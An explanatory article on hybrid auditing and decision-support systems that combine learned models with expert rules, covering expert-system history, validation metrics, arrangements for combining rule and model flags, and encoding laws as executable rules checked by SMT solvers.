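# Combining Learned Models and Expert Rules in Auditing and Decision Support

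## What a hybrid system is and what it means to validate one

In auditing and decision support, a hybrid system is a computer system whose output depends on both a learned model and explicit rules. A learned model is fitted to past examples and then produces scores, labels or text for new ones. It can be as small as a regression with three inputs or as big as the large language model behind a chatbot. A rule states that certain conditions lead to a certain conclusion or action. Accounting firms, hospitals and benefit offices all apply written criteria to large numbers of records. Rules can reproduce those criteria almost word for word, while learned models are better at handling records that are incomplete, irregular or in prose.

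*Reducing Risk in the Enterprise*, Clemmons and Henry's 2005 proposal for an audit expert system, uses a 1973 definition of auditing. Under that definition, an auditor systematically gathers and evaluates evidence about economic assertions, establishes how closely they correspond to set criteria, and reports the result to interested users. The paper lists financial statement, compliance and operational audits. In a wider sense, auditing also includes checking patient records against a treatment guideline or benefit files against the regulations.

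A decision about one person also applies criteria, but its mistakes have different consequences from those in an audit and fall on different people. An auditor gives an opinion on a whole body of records, and can sample, seek more evidence, and disregard errors too small to change the overall picture. A wrong refusal of a benefit falls entirely on one applicant, who needs a reason and a way to contest it. A flagged record in an audit normally leads to an inquiry, whereas in a benefit office the program's output may be the decision itself. An error rate that an audit team would accept can therefore be intolerable for benefit decisions.

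### The same payments under rules and under a learned model

Suppose a company wants to check its outgoing payments and writes three rules:

- Approval rule: IF a payment exceeds 10,000 euros AND only one person approved it, THEN mark it "approval missing".
- Duplicate rule: IF supplier, invoice number and amount all match an earlier payment, THEN mark it "possible duplicate".
- Hold rule: IF a payment carries the mark "approval missing" AND the supplier joined the register less than 30 days ago, THEN hold the payment.

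These rules, together with facts such as the supplier register, make up the knowledge base. A rule engine applies the stored rules to a case and always returns the same result for the same input. For example, if a payment of 12,400 euros to a nine-day-old supplier has one approver, the approval rule adds a new fact, the mark "approval missing". That fact and the supplier's age satisfy the two conditions of the hold rule, so the engine holds the payment. Programmers call this forward chaining, because the engine works from facts towards conclusions. An engine can also chain backward, starting from a possible conclusion, such as "this payment should be held", and looking for the facts that would establish it. Either way, it can print a trace, the list of facts and rules that produced the output.

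Real audit rules are often like this. *Review of Expert Systems in Auditing*, a 1989 survey by O'Leary and Watkins, describes PAYPER, a prototype that checked payroll files. It tested whether single fields, such as hours worked and rate of pay, fell within limits, and whether hours times rate plus vacation pay did too. Sixty hours a week and ninety euros an hour may each be plausible, but the resulting weekly wage of 5,400 euros is not.

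Now consider a second payment to the same new supplier: 9,900 euros, again with one approver. None of the three rules applies. A learned model may treat it quite differently. Suppose an analyst fits a logistic regression to several thousand past payments that auditors had labelled sound or faulty. The regression adds up weighted features and converts the sum *z* into a score between 0 and 1 by the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Say the fitting has produced

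z = −4 + 2.5 × (new supplier) + 2 × (amount just under the approval limit) + 1 × (single approver),

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not. The payment of 9,900 euros gets z = 1.5 and a score of about 0.82. The payment of 12,400 euros, which the rules stopped, gets z = −0.5 and only 0.38. Nobody wrote a rule about amounts just under the limit; in the past data such payments often turned out to be faulty, and the weight reflects that.

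The company has a hybrid system once it adds a rule that uses the score, such as one requiring a reviewer to look at any payment scoring above 0.8. Both payments now receive attention, for different reasons. If the reviewer releases a payment despite a hold, that is an override, a departure by a person or component from another component's result. The 0.8 rule is an expert rule if a person wrote it and a learned rule if an algorithm or language model proposed it. A careful company records each rule's provenance, meaning where it came from, who approved it and when. The company also needs a policy on whether the system may add facts, rules or past experience to its own store without outside review, which is called unsupervised accumulation.

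Older literature uses "hybrid" more loosely. Clemmons and Henry propose a system that combines case-based reasoning, which retrieves similar past cases and adapts their solutions, with fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be true to a degree. Such a system can be built without fitting any part of it to data.

### Expert systems and the difficulty of getting knowledge out of experts

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers and companies built expert systems, programs that relied on rules alone and were meant to reproduce a specialist's reasoning in a narrow field. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, mention systems that configured computers for the manufacturer Digital Equipment, helped doctors choose chemotherapy and supported commercial lending in a bank.

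Auditing followed in the early 1980s. O'Leary and Watkins identify the first system as AUDITOR, which Dungan built in 1983 to estimate the probability that a customer's balance would prove uncollectable. CFILE, later called Loan Probe, from the accounting firm Peat Marwick, is better documented. *Interim Report on the Development of an Expert System* (Kelly, Ribar and Willingham, 1986) describes how it helped auditors judge how large a reserve a bank should hold against a doubtful loan. Its questions began with collateral and stopped there if accessible bank deposits covered the loan. Otherwise, they went on to the borrower's finances, loan history and expected cash flow. One rule rated short-term liquidity as moderate if the quick ratio (liquid assets against short-term debts) was weak, the current ratio (all current assets against the same debts) was moderate but falling, and the loan officer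 considered liquidity strong. A user could press a key to see the rule behind any question.

Building such a system was slow, mostly because of knowledge acquisition, the field's term for finding out what experts know and putting it in a form that a program can use. Experts are scarce and their time is expensive. Developers also have to understand the subject well enough to ask the right questions. O'Leary and Watkins report that the team behind a Danish system for auditing value added tax almost had to become tax auditors themselves. They also cite research by Biggs and colleagues, who found that auditors do not generally think in if-then rules, so some of their knowledge may be lost when it is converted into rules.

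Two projects at Peat Marwick suggest how much of the development time went into extracting unwritten judgment. CFILE took about three person-years, while a single researcher built a system for interpreting an accounting standard on futures contracts in several weeks, including the time spent learning the software. The professional literature supplied much of the guidance for the futures system, but the knowledge for CFILE had to come largely from bank auditors. The gap in development time is large, although the two tasks surely differed in other ways too.

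Finished systems then had to be kept up to date. Soloway and colleagues (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON, the program that configured Digital's computers, had grown over seven years to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. That is roughly a dozen changed rules every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but its maintainers found it harder and harder to change, and Digital developed a new rule language for its successor.

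Learning from data avoids the interviews, and it is the only option when there is little expertise to collect. In 1987, Hall and colleagues asked which organisations Pennsylvania should audit to recover the most money. Nobody understood this question well, so they used a genetic algorithm, a program that recombines and mutates sets of characteristics to find better ones. O'Leary and Watkins call Hall and colleagues' system the first audit system able to learn.

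Large learned models are harder to read and edit than rules. A person can read the four numbers in the payment regression above, but a large neural network has millions or billions of weights, and in general no single weight stands for a condition such as "the supplier is new". When the company raises its approval limit to 15,000 euros, an editor can change one number in the approval rule and predict the effect. A large network has no corresponding line to edit, so someone has to retrain it, and the old data contain no examples of how people behave just under the new limit. Language models can now also draft rules, which puts part of their output in a form that people can read and correct, but someone still has to verify that the drafts are right.

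### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a rule set is well formed and consistent and matches its specification. Validation checks that the rules give correct answers about the world, or about the law they are meant to capture. *Building the Right System Right* quotes the software engineer Barry Boehm's 1984 distinction between building the system right (verification) and building the right system (validation).

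Much of verification needs no knowledge of the subject. O'Keefe and O'Leary describe several structural faults that a program can search for. Two rules conflict if the same conditions lead to contradictory conclusions, as when one rule holds a payment and another releases it. A rule is redundant if a broader one already covers it. For example, a rule that marks large single-approver payments on Fridays adds nothing to the approval rule. Rules are circular if a chain of them leads back to its starting point. Other faults are conditions that no case can satisfy and conclusions that are neither used by another rule nor part of the system's output. O'Keefe and O'Leary call these faults anomalies rather than errors, since a developer may have intended them, and they warn that real errors can exist without any known anomaly.

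The approval rule shows how a rule set can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the company's policy requires two approvals for any *purchase* above 10,000 euros, but the specification has "payment" instead. The rule follows the specification exactly, conflicts with no other rule, and covers cases that no other rule covers. Auditors then check 400 past purchases by hand and find 12 that lacked a required second approval. The rule flags seven of them but misses the other five, which the company paid for in instalments, each below the limit. Consistency checks could not have found this mistake, because the specification itself misstates the policy. Someone had to look at actual purchases to find it.

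O'Keefe and O'Leary observe that an expert system is both a piece of software and a model of human knowledge, so the software may be free of faults while the model is wrong. They add that a model can be valid for one use and not for another. For example, the faulty approval rule would do no harm in a company that always pays invoices in a single sum. They also warn that a poorly validated system with a beautiful interface may be dangerous, because its polish encourages users to trust it more than they should.

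### Counting right and wrong answers

Validation requires cases with known answers, and these should be held-out data, meaning that they were not used to build the system. A model with enough weights can memorise its training examples and score perfectly on them. Rules can have the same problem if an expert keeps adjusting their thresholds until every known case comes out right.

Suppose a system checks 1,000 held-out payments, of which 20 are faulty, with these results:

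| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 945 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly problems, here 15 of 50, or 30%. Recall is the share of true problems that the system flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The base rate is the share of problems among all cases, here 2%. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 96%. A program that never flagged anything would reach 98%, so high accuracy alone does not show that a system is good at finding problems.

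Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If 100 of the 1,000 payments were faulty, and the system still caught 75% of faulty payments and wrongly flagged the same small fraction of sound ones, it would produce 75 correct flags and about 32 false ones. Precision would rise from 30% to about 70%. Precision measured on a test set with many problems therefore overstates the system's precision on ordinary records, where problems are rare.

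Precision and recall also depend on where the company sets its threshold. AUC (short for "area under the curve") needs no threshold. It is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two faulty payments score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a faulty payment with a sound one, and the faulty payment scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. Because AUC compares pairs, it is insensitive to the base rate, so a reviewer cannot use it to predict how many of tomorrow's flags will be false.

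All these figures assume that someone has the right answers, which is often doubtful in auditing. Kelly and colleagues tested CFILE on 16 loans at four banks. Its conclusions matched those of the partner whose judgment it modelled on nine of the ten loans he reviewed, but matched those of a second partner on only 11 of 16. A program that always answered "no reserve" would have matched the first partner on seven of his ten loans, so the nine matches are less impressive than they look. The two partners agreed on nine of ten loans without the program, so the lower match with the second partner was not simply a difference of opinion between them. Kelly and colleagues suspected that people understood the program's questions differently. The engine always gave the same result for the same inputs, but many of those inputs were users' judgments, and on the six harder loans, runs by different users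 gave the same result in only five of 16 comparisons.

Even full agreement with both partners would have shown only that the program reproduced their opinion. Auditors can at least find out eventually whether a loan was repaid. In many other areas of auditing, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge, no feedback ever shows which decisions were correct, and the profession judges work by the process recorded in the working papers. In those areas, the "faulty" column in a table like the one above contains only the faults that auditors found. If they overlooked ten more faulty payments among the 1,000, and the system missed the same ten, the test reports a recall of 75%, but the true recall is 15 of 30, or 50%.

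## Dividing the work between rules and learned models

The payments company described earlier combined its rules with its regression by adding one rule, which sent every case scoring above 0.8 to a reviewer. There are many other ways to combine the two. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) lists thirteen for language models alone. The options differ in which component makes the final decision, what happens when the components disagree, what an auditor can later reconstruct from the log, and how the combined system usually fails.

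### Rules for the clear cases, a model for the rest

In one common arrangement, a rule engine settles every case that its rules cover and passes the rest to a learned model. The engine must therefore be able to return yes, no or unknown. Handschuh and colleagues give the example of a master's programme that requires a recognised bachelor's degree and a C1 certificate in English. The rules admit Nora, whose file contains the certificate, and reject Tomas, whose file records a failed test. Yara's file has an IELTS score of 7.0, which no rule mentions, so a language model assesses it. An engine that treated every missing fact as false would have rejected Yara too.

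Where a rule applies, its decision is final. The designer has to choose how to handle the remaining cases. Handschuh and colleagues attach the model's assessment to the file as a note and leave the decision to an admissions officer. If the system acted on the assessment directly, the model would make the final decision on the hardest cases. Handschuh and colleagues also advise against using the model's confidence to determine which cases it handles.

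The rules and the model never decide the same case, so they cannot disagree. This is also the main weakness, because nothing else checks the result when a rule covers a case its author never thought of. The approval rule that overlooked purchases paid in instalments, for example, would have passed them as clear cases. A company can find such errors by also sending a random sample of the rule-decided cases to the model or a person. The log can hold a full trace for cases decided by rules, and the model's input and answer for the others. It should distinguish an answer of "unclear" from a failed call to the model.

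In a stricter version, the rules settle everything of substance and the model only words the result. *Aurora* (Lugones, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) presents a course adviser for university students that works this way. A database query removes courses the student has already taken, a program in the logic language Prolog checks prerequisites and credit limits, and a language model turns the remaining options into advice. On 20 queries in a simulated setting, its answers had an average similarity of 0.93 to answers written by experts, compared with 0.68 for a language model alone. But the model alone had no access to the course catalogue, so much of the difference may come from the data rather than the rules. The wording can still go wrong, so Handschuh and colleagues have their system test whether the model's reply contains the decision the rules reached.

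### A model scores, rules veto or escalate

The model can also come first, scoring every case or proposing an action, and rules then determine the outcome. The 0.8 rule is an escalation because it sends high-scoring cases to a reviewer. A veto would be a rule that blocks any payment to a barred account, however low the payment's fraud score. When a rule conflicts with the model's output, the rule takes precedence, and the log can show both the proposal and the rule that stopped it.

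A veto protects only against errors that its author foresaw. If a faulty payment scores 0.1 and matches no rule, it goes through. Vetoes can also be too strict. Handschuh and colleagues had a small language model extract facts from documents, and a rule accepted a value only if it came with a verbatim quotation from the source. The model scored 60% on its own but 45% with the rule, because the rule rejected correct values.

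Some failures arise between the model and the rules. Handschuh and colleagues examined one system in which ordinary program code rewrote the model's answers before the rules received them. The code changed "unclear" answers to "yes" or "no" and recorded "yes" when the model was unreachable. The rules then worked correctly on false inputs, and the only trace in the log was a note in a text field.

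Rules can also adjust a score without overruling it. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patching the Blind Spots*, tried this at eBay with a fraud model consisting of many decision trees. Other decisions depend on such a model's scores, so the company cannot change it casually. The team left the model untouched and added rules that raise the score of matching transactions. Each rule has a lift, which is the fraud rate among high-scoring transactions that match the rule, divided by the rate among comparable transactions. The system expresses the model's score as a percentile *p* and computes

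new log odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) + the sum of ln(lift) over all matching rules.

Adding ln(lift) to the log-odds multiplies the odds by the lift. A transaction at the 90th percentile has odds of 9 to 1, so a rule with a lift of 2 makes them 18 to 1 and moves the transaction to about 0.947. A conversion table then maps the result back to the old scale, so the existing cut-off still works. Switching the rules off restores the original score.

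Neither the model nor the rules always decide the result here, because a low score can outweigh a rule and several rules together can outweigh a low score. The log can show exactly how much each rule contributed. However, if two rules describe the same pattern in different terms, both add their full lift to the sum, which counts the same evidence twice.

### Combining flags

Rules and a model can also screen every case separately, with a fixed policy for combining their flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 payments are improper. A rule flags 150 payments, 45 of them improper. A model flags 300, 60 of them improper. Fifty payments carry both flags, and 30 of these are improper. Reviewing a payment takes 20 minutes.

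| Payments reviewed | Cases | Improper found | Precision | Recall | Reviewer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the rule | 150 | 45 | 30% | 45% | 50 h |
| Flagged by the model | 300 | 60 | 20% | 60% | 100 h |
| Flagged by either | 400 | 75 | 18.75% | 75% | 133 h 20 min |
| Flagged by both | 50 | 30 | 60% | 30% | 16 h 40 min |

Reviewing every payment with at least one flag finds the most improper payments. Compared with using the model alone, it finds 15 more but takes an extra 33 hours and 20 minutes, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes for each additional improper payment. Reviewing only payments with both flags takes just 33 minutes for each improper payment found, but misses 70 of the 100.

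Part of the gain from combining flags comes from reviewing more payments. Suppose the reviewers have only 100 hours, enough for 300 payments. If they review the 300 that the model flags, they find 60 improper ones. They could instead review the 50 payments with both flags (30 improper), the 100 with only the rule's flag (15 improper), and a random 150 of the 250 with only the model's flag, of which 12% are improper (18 on average). They would then find 63 on average, so the rule adds three improper payments, compared with the 15 it adds when reviewers have time to check every flagged payment.

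The result also depends on how often the rule and the model make the same mistakes. The rule misses 55 improper payments and the model misses 40. In the table, both miss 25, close to the 22 expected if their misses were independent. If the rule caught only improper payments that the model also catches, and the false alarms overlapped as before, there would be 385 flagged payments. Reviewing them all would take more than 128 hours, about 28 more than reviewing only the model's flags, and would find the same 60 improper payments.

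Requiring both flags works better in that situation, because 65 payments carry both and 45 of them are improper. This policy does worse when the model and the rule share false alarms. If the model repeated all 105 of the rule's false alarms, and the improper payments overlapped as in the table, 135 payments would carry both flags and precision would drop from 60% to 22%. In the extreme case, the model flags every payment that the rule flags. Reviewing payments with either flag is then the same as using the model alone, and requiring both flags is the same as using the rule alone.

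For payments, Handschuh and colleagues describe a policy called a fail-safe union. The designer ranks the outcomes from least to most strict as release, hold and block, and the system applies the strictest outcome that any component returns. If a model returns no result, the system treats that as a hold. The log records which component determined the outcome. Each added component brings more false alarms, so someone has to keep measuring how many sound payments the system holds. If a company instead reviews a payment only when both the rules and the model flag it, errors are harder to notice, because payments with a single flag never reach a reviewer. The company should therefore log single flags and check a sample of them.

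Standard journal entry tests, which select ledger entries by fixed criteria, tend to flag a huge number of transactions, according to *AuditCopilot* (2025). In *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*, Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2026) designed two ways to shorten these lists by combining the tests with a learned anomaly detector. One keeps only entries that both a test and the detector flag. The other gives the test results to the detector as additional inputs, so the detector learns how much each test matters.

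Their experiment is a limited guide to choosing between "either" and "both" because the team generated 51,076 synthetic transactions and based the 573 anomalies among them on the same four tests. For example, it altered the account and user of 20 of the 1,000 largest transactions, the group that one of the tests selects. Such data cannot show how much an auditor would miss by requiring both flags when real anomalies lie outside every test. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026) reports that studies in this field commonly use one organisation's data and plant only a few kinds of anomaly.

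### Language models that write rules or call them

A language model can draft rules that an engine then executes, as in two recent systems, the Aethis engine and RuleChef. Once a company adopts the rules, the engine alone decides individual cases. Any disagreement arises during drafting, when a draft gives the wrong answer on a test case. The log can contain the source text, each draft, the error messages and who approved the final version.

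In a small trial by Handschuh and colleagues, all five drafting runs ended with a rule that passed every hidden test case. When the error message named the correction needed, the model repaired its draft at the first request in ten of ten cases, compared with five of ten when it did not. The danger is that a well-formed rule can still misstate the norm. The engine will then apply the mistake to every case, and the trace will show nothing wrong.

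A language model can also direct an investigation, choosing which records to open and which fixed checking programs to run, as in AUDITFLOW, a system for financial audits. The checking programs are reliable on the inputs they receive, but the model determines the conclusion unless something outside it can block that conclusion. The model may skip a necessary check, supply the wrong figures or misreport the result. An auditor can detect all three errors from a log of every call with its inputs and outputs, but finding a skipped check also requires a list of the checks the case needed.

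Handschuh and colleagues let their own agents mark a task as finished only if the log contains the required evidence. They also warn against checks that a system runs and records but that don't affect the outcome, because these look like safeguards during a design review. Checks that affect the outcome can help a great deal. Handschuh and colleagues cite Kambhampati and colleagues (2024), who found that a language model alone produced executable plans in about 12% of cases. In one planning domain, the figure rose to 82% when a sound checker returned the errors and the model tried again.

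### Expert rules as training labels

Rules can also help train a model before the system handles any case. Experts write the rules, a program applies them to old records, and the results serve as training labels. This is useful when confirmed cases are scarce. *CleverCatch* (2025) uses this method for fraud by healthcare providers, with one group of rules about unusually costly choices and another about opioid prescriptions. The rule-based labels alone reached an AUC of about 0.64, which is better than chance but weak. Leaving out the opioid rules reduced recall among the 100 highest-ranked providers by 8%, and leaving out the cost rules hurt performance more.

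At run time the model determines the final decision, and the rules are not applied unless someone runs them alongside it. The log can record which rule produced each training label, but not a rule-based reason for a particular decision. Disagreements between the model and its labels during training are worth checking because they may indicate an error in a rule.

A model trained on labels from rules typically fails by reproducing the rules' mistakes. Suppose the company trains a model on the labels from the payment rule in the table above. The rule labels 150 payments improper, but 105 of them are sound, and it labels 55 improper payments sound. A model that imitated the rule perfectly would score 100% on held-out payments labelled by the same rule, but its true precision would be 30% and its true recall 45%. The test set therefore needs labels from another source, such as a manual review.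 The problem is smaller when the rules themselves define the correct answer. For example, a program that labels invented applications according to the written admission requirements produces correct labels if it encodes the requirements correctly.

### Measured comparisons

Handschuh and colleagues report results from an October 2026 hackathon that allow a direct comparison of rules, a model and a hybrid. One team built an agent that decided whether to pay 500 synthetic invoices, 300 of which it should have refused. A language model with 8 billion parameters paid 178 of the 300, and checks written in code paid 89. Combined in a fail-safe union, the two paid none, but they also held seven of the 200 legitimate invoices, compared with two for the model alone.

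The same team's blind run, before it added further checks, is probably a better guide. Of 600 invoices that the agent should have refused, the model would have paid 337 and the code checks 174, but only 29 got past both. If the two had failed independently, about 98 would have. They evidently tended to fail on different invoices, which is when it helps to refuse any invoice that either one rejects. The figures come from the team's own result files, and Handschuh and colleagues did not rerun the experiment.

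In the 500-invoice set, 60% of the invoices were bad, but only 1% of the 10,000 payments above are improper. Holding 3.5% of the sound payments would mean about 347 false alarms, so even if the union caught all 100 improper payments, its precision would be only 22%.

*SECUREVENT* (2026) compares the same three options for detecting attacks in streams of computer events. The rules had a false positive rate of 0.00% but missed some kinds of attack. A statistical detector found more attacks but wrongly flagged 1.21% of normal events. The hybrid caught many of those additional attacks with a false positive rate of 0.00%. The events were synthetic, and the paper is not presented as a benchmark.

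Combining detectors does not always help. In *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, Nahimana and Gaba (2026) tested detectors on 1.43 million synthetic transactions, of which about 1,700 were laundering. Simple rules that flagged large and cross-border transfers caught 525 of these but raised 151,939 false alerts. At 20 minutes an alert, reviewing all the flagged transactions would take more than 50,000 hours. LightGBM, a widely used program for fitting ensembles of decision trees, caught 64 laundering transactions and raised eight false alerts, and reviewing all 72 would take 24 hours.

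The two results are hard to compare directly because Nahimana and Gaba set LightGBM's threshold for about 90% precision, at the expense of recall. Their ranking results allow a fairer comparison. The 5% of transactions that LightGBM scored highest, about 71,000, contained 34% of the laundering cases, while the rules caught 31% with more than twice as many alerts. The model was clearly better on these data, but by much less than a direct comparison of the alerts suggests.

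Nahimana and Gaba also fitted a combination of six learned detectors, without the rules. It caught 59 cases with six false alerts, slightly fewer of each than LightGBM alone. Almost all the fitted weight was on LightGBM because the other detectors added little to it, so the combination behaved like LightGBM with a stricter threshold.

The eBay experiment compares a hybrid with a model alone, under conditions closer to actual operation. Language models wrote the rules after receiving summaries of the fraud model's weaknesses. Qu and colleagues measured the change in recall at equal precision and subtracted any gain they could have got from the old model by moving its threshold. This guards against the error in the 100-hour example, where extra work looks like better detection. The rules raised recall by 2.26 percentage points. Cautiously training the model further on recent data lowered recall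 by 7.69 points. Qu and colleagues attribute this decline to bias in the original training data, which contained only transactions that earlier filters had let through.

The change in recall depended heavily on which language model wrote the rules. It was −0.28 points with one of the three models and +3.88 with another, and the 2.26 points is the average across all three. On a public benchmark for bank account fraud, the rules changed recall by less than 0.3 points in either direction. Qu and colleagues have not yet deployed the method. They also did not compare the language models with a conventional algorithm for finding rules, so it is still unclear whether language models are worth using for this step.

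### Choosing an arrangement

If a written norm settles the question, as an approval limit does, rules should normally decide and a model should at most read the documents. A short norm may not need a hybrid. Handschuh and colleagues tested intake interviews in which a language model either applied the rules itself or, in the hybrid, left them to an engine. With up to 48 questions, the model alone was right in at least 58 of 60 runs. It was right in 39 of 60 runs at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96, while the hybrid made no mistakes in 770 runs across all lengths. An organisation may still want the engine for its trace, even with a short norm. Where no norm defines the problem, as with "suspicious" payments, rules record only what experts suspect, and there is less reason to let them overrule a model.

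Good labelled data are a reason to use a model trained on them. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), a study of bank accounts that pass on stolen money, the yield of alerts rose from 61% with rules to more than 89% with LightGBM. A large language model cannot replace such data. In a *ReguSim* (2026) test on 900 simulated trading records, logistic regression beat every language model tested at spotting market manipulation, by 18.4 to 28.6 points on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Labels can also mislead, as in the eBay data, so a designer should ask which cases could never have been labelled. Without labels, the realistic choices are expert rules, a model trained on labels generated by rules, or an anomaly detector that needs no labels.

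The best way to combine flags depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the payments example, adding the rule to the model takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes of review per additional improper payment found. If a reviewer costs 60 euros an hour, that is 133 euros, so adding the rule is worthwhile when the company recovers more than this on average. A fail-safe union makes sense when a wrong hold does far less harm than a wrong release. It suits benefit claims poorly, because holding a rightful payment may leave someone without rent money. Since neither holding nor releasing a benefit payment is a safe default, disagreements between the rule and the model should go to a caseworker, who needs to see both results.

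Rules that people can edit are a better fit when the norm changes often, for the reasons given earlier about approval limits and retraining. Rules have more difficulty keeping up with changes in behaviour. *SAT-BO* (2025) reports that developers typically add new verification rules only after a fraud has exposed the gap. Learned models have a similar delay, because they need labelled examples of the new behaviour. Rules that adjust a frozen model can help during part of that delay. Qu and colleagues tested such rules in an offline replay on an older eBay production model. They calibrated the rules on one month, and precision at equal recall stayed 5.64 points higher on average over the next seven months. Training labels made from rules are the least suitable choice when the norm keeps changing, because every amendment requires new labels, a new model and new tests.

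## Turning laws, standards and expert knowledge into executable rules

Before an engine can apply a written norm, someone has to turn the text into rules. In 1986, Sergot, Sadri, Kowalski and colleagues wrote the British Nationality Act 1981 as a Prolog program. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) describes the program as a foundational result in computational law. Each of its rules has one conclusion and a list of conditions, and the program treats a statement as false whenever it cannot prove it. This convention, called negation as failure, makes exceptions easier to handle because nobody has to record all the ones that do not apply. However, a missing fact also counts as a no, and Yara would have lost her place on the master's programme as a result.

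Since about 2020, several governments have taken up a related idea called rules as code, which means writing an executable version of a law while drafting the law. According to Simpson and colleagues, programmes in New Zealand, France and Germany let legislative drafters build decision trees with visual tools, but these trees grow very fast as exceptions nest inside exceptions. Drafters who write the text and code together can still reword a sentence that turns out to be ambiguous, unlike people who encode an existing law.

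### From clause to approved rule

Suppose clause 4 of the payments company's purchasing policy requires a second approval for purchases above 10,000 euros, unless the supplier has a framework contract. Clause 9, in a chapter on supplier conduct, removes that exemption for suppliers under investigation.

The first step is to choose the authoritative text. For their rules on British naturalisation, Simpson and colleagues used the Act, Home Office guidance and the notes to the application form. Such sources differ in authority, since the notes to a form cannot change an Act. The team should therefore decide beforehand which source prevails, and record the edition of each. It also has to find all the relevant passages. A team that received only clause 4 would write a rule that leaves out suppliers under investigation.

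Next, the team defines typed fields, which specify the facts the rules may use and the values each fact can take. The construction insurance rules in *Confidently Wrong* have 14 fields, including the project's value in millions of pounds and the origin of a defect, which has five permitted answers. Each field also needs a precise definition. The approval rule missed purchases paid in instalments because its amount field recorded the payment rather than the full purchase.

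Defining fields can be a large part of turning a text into rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes Automated Reasoning checks, an Amazon service that translates a policy into logic and then checks a chatbot's answers against it. The service produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables, which are its equivalent of fields, from a 274-page document.

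A person or a language model then drafts the rules and links each one to its source clause. Rules learned from past cases have no source clause. Simpson and colleagues label every passage of the source and instruct the model to cite the labels. A program looks up each citation and stores the cited text with the rule. If the citation is missing or invalid, the program picks the passage with the most similar meaning, which may be a related but wrong clause. *ABDA-NL* (2026) describes a tool that also uses a language model to turn plain English into formal rules. Two runs on the same request may produce different rules.

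A valid link only shows that the clause exists, so a reviewer still has to compare the rule with the text, which is easier if the rule is readable. In *Logical English for Law*, Kowalski, Dávila and colleagues (2023) present a restricted form of English that runs as a logic program, with examples from Italian citizenship law and the US tax code. They claim that people can understand it without training in computing or logic. Readability helps less with finding omissions, because reading a correct rule for clause 4 doesn't show a reviewer that the rule for clause 9 is missing.

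Experts therefore write test cases with expected answers. Simpson and colleagues ask for ordinary cases, edge cases and cases that test the exceptions, each with the answer "eligible", "ineligible" or "undetermined". For the purchasing policy, the set should include a purchase of exactly 10,000 euros and a supplier that has a framework contract but is under investigation. The experts should decide the expected answers from the text before they see the engine's output. The team reruns the cases after every change.

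Once the team has verified the rules, which it can do with the solver described below, someone with authority over the policy approves them and the team stores them as a fixed version. Aethis, the company behind *Confidently Wrong*, and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, both save versions that nobody can alter. An amendment creates a new version, so a caseworker can still repeat an old decision under the rules that applied when it was made.

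### Exceptions to exceptions

Clauses 4 and 9 together form a common legal pattern: required unless B applies, unless C overrides B. Here B means that the supplier has a framework contract, and C means that the supplier is under investigation. For purchases above 10,000 euros, a second approval is required if and only if B is false or C is true:

required = (not B) or C.

A hasty reader may instead take the text to mean "unless B or C", which gives (not B) and (not C). The truth table shows both versions.

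| Framework contract (B) | Under investigation (C) | Second approval required | Misreading "unless B or C" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The misreading exempts every supplier under investigation, which is the opposite of what clause 9 is meant to do. The two versions give different results only when C is true, meaning the supplier is under investigation, so both would pass a test set that includes no such supplier.

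The table also shows which missing facts matter. If the supplier has no framework contract, the approval is required whatever the answer to C, so the engine can return a result without that answer. If the supplier has a contract and nobody has recorded whether an investigation is under way, the correct result is "unknown". A program using negation as failure would treat the missing record as proof that there is no investigation and waive the approval.

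Longer chains work the same way. Simpson and colleagues invented a law on spacecraft crews that requires 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence (A). People aged 60 or over are exempt (B), but not for orbital missions (C), and anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt in any case (D). An applicant passes if

A or (B and not C) or D.

A 59-year-old applicant with 1,000 hours and no licence passes because D is true, even though A and B are false. In March 2026, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 rejected this applicant in all three runs. Simpson and colleagues call this kind of error exception chain collapse, and say that most models they tested treated the exemption for experienced pilots as if it depended on age.

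### What an SMT solver can check

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that takes logical and numerical constraints and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. Some problems are too hard for it to finish, but rules like these are usually easy. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett used an SMT solver to compare encodings of Texas statutes, and every query took less than a second.

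In an example from An and colleagues, a chatbot wrongly tells a senior citizen that $35.40 is not enough to enter a park in the low season. The ticket costs $37.50. A 40% senior discount and a $10 processing fee bring it to $32.50, or $35.75 with 10% tax. But the policy also lets visitors buy credit at 60 cents per dollar of admission, and caps the discount at 25% for anyone who uses it. When the service asked for a case in which this visitor could enter, the solver found one that uses credit. With the smaller discount and the fee, the ticket costs $38.125 before tax. The visitor covers $15 of that with credit bought for $9 and pays the other $23.125 in cash, which comes to about $35.34 with tax.

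To look for contradictions, a developer asks the solver for a case that satisfies the conditions and conclusions of two rules. An and colleagues found a contradiction in their translation of an airline's refund policy. One rule ruled out a refund for passengers who did not travel although the flight operated, and another granted one to passengers who were denied boarding. For someone denied boarding on a flight that operated, no value of "refund" satisfies both rules. Checking only whether the two rules can both hold, without requiring that both apply, would have missed this, because they can both hold when, for example, the flight is cancelled.

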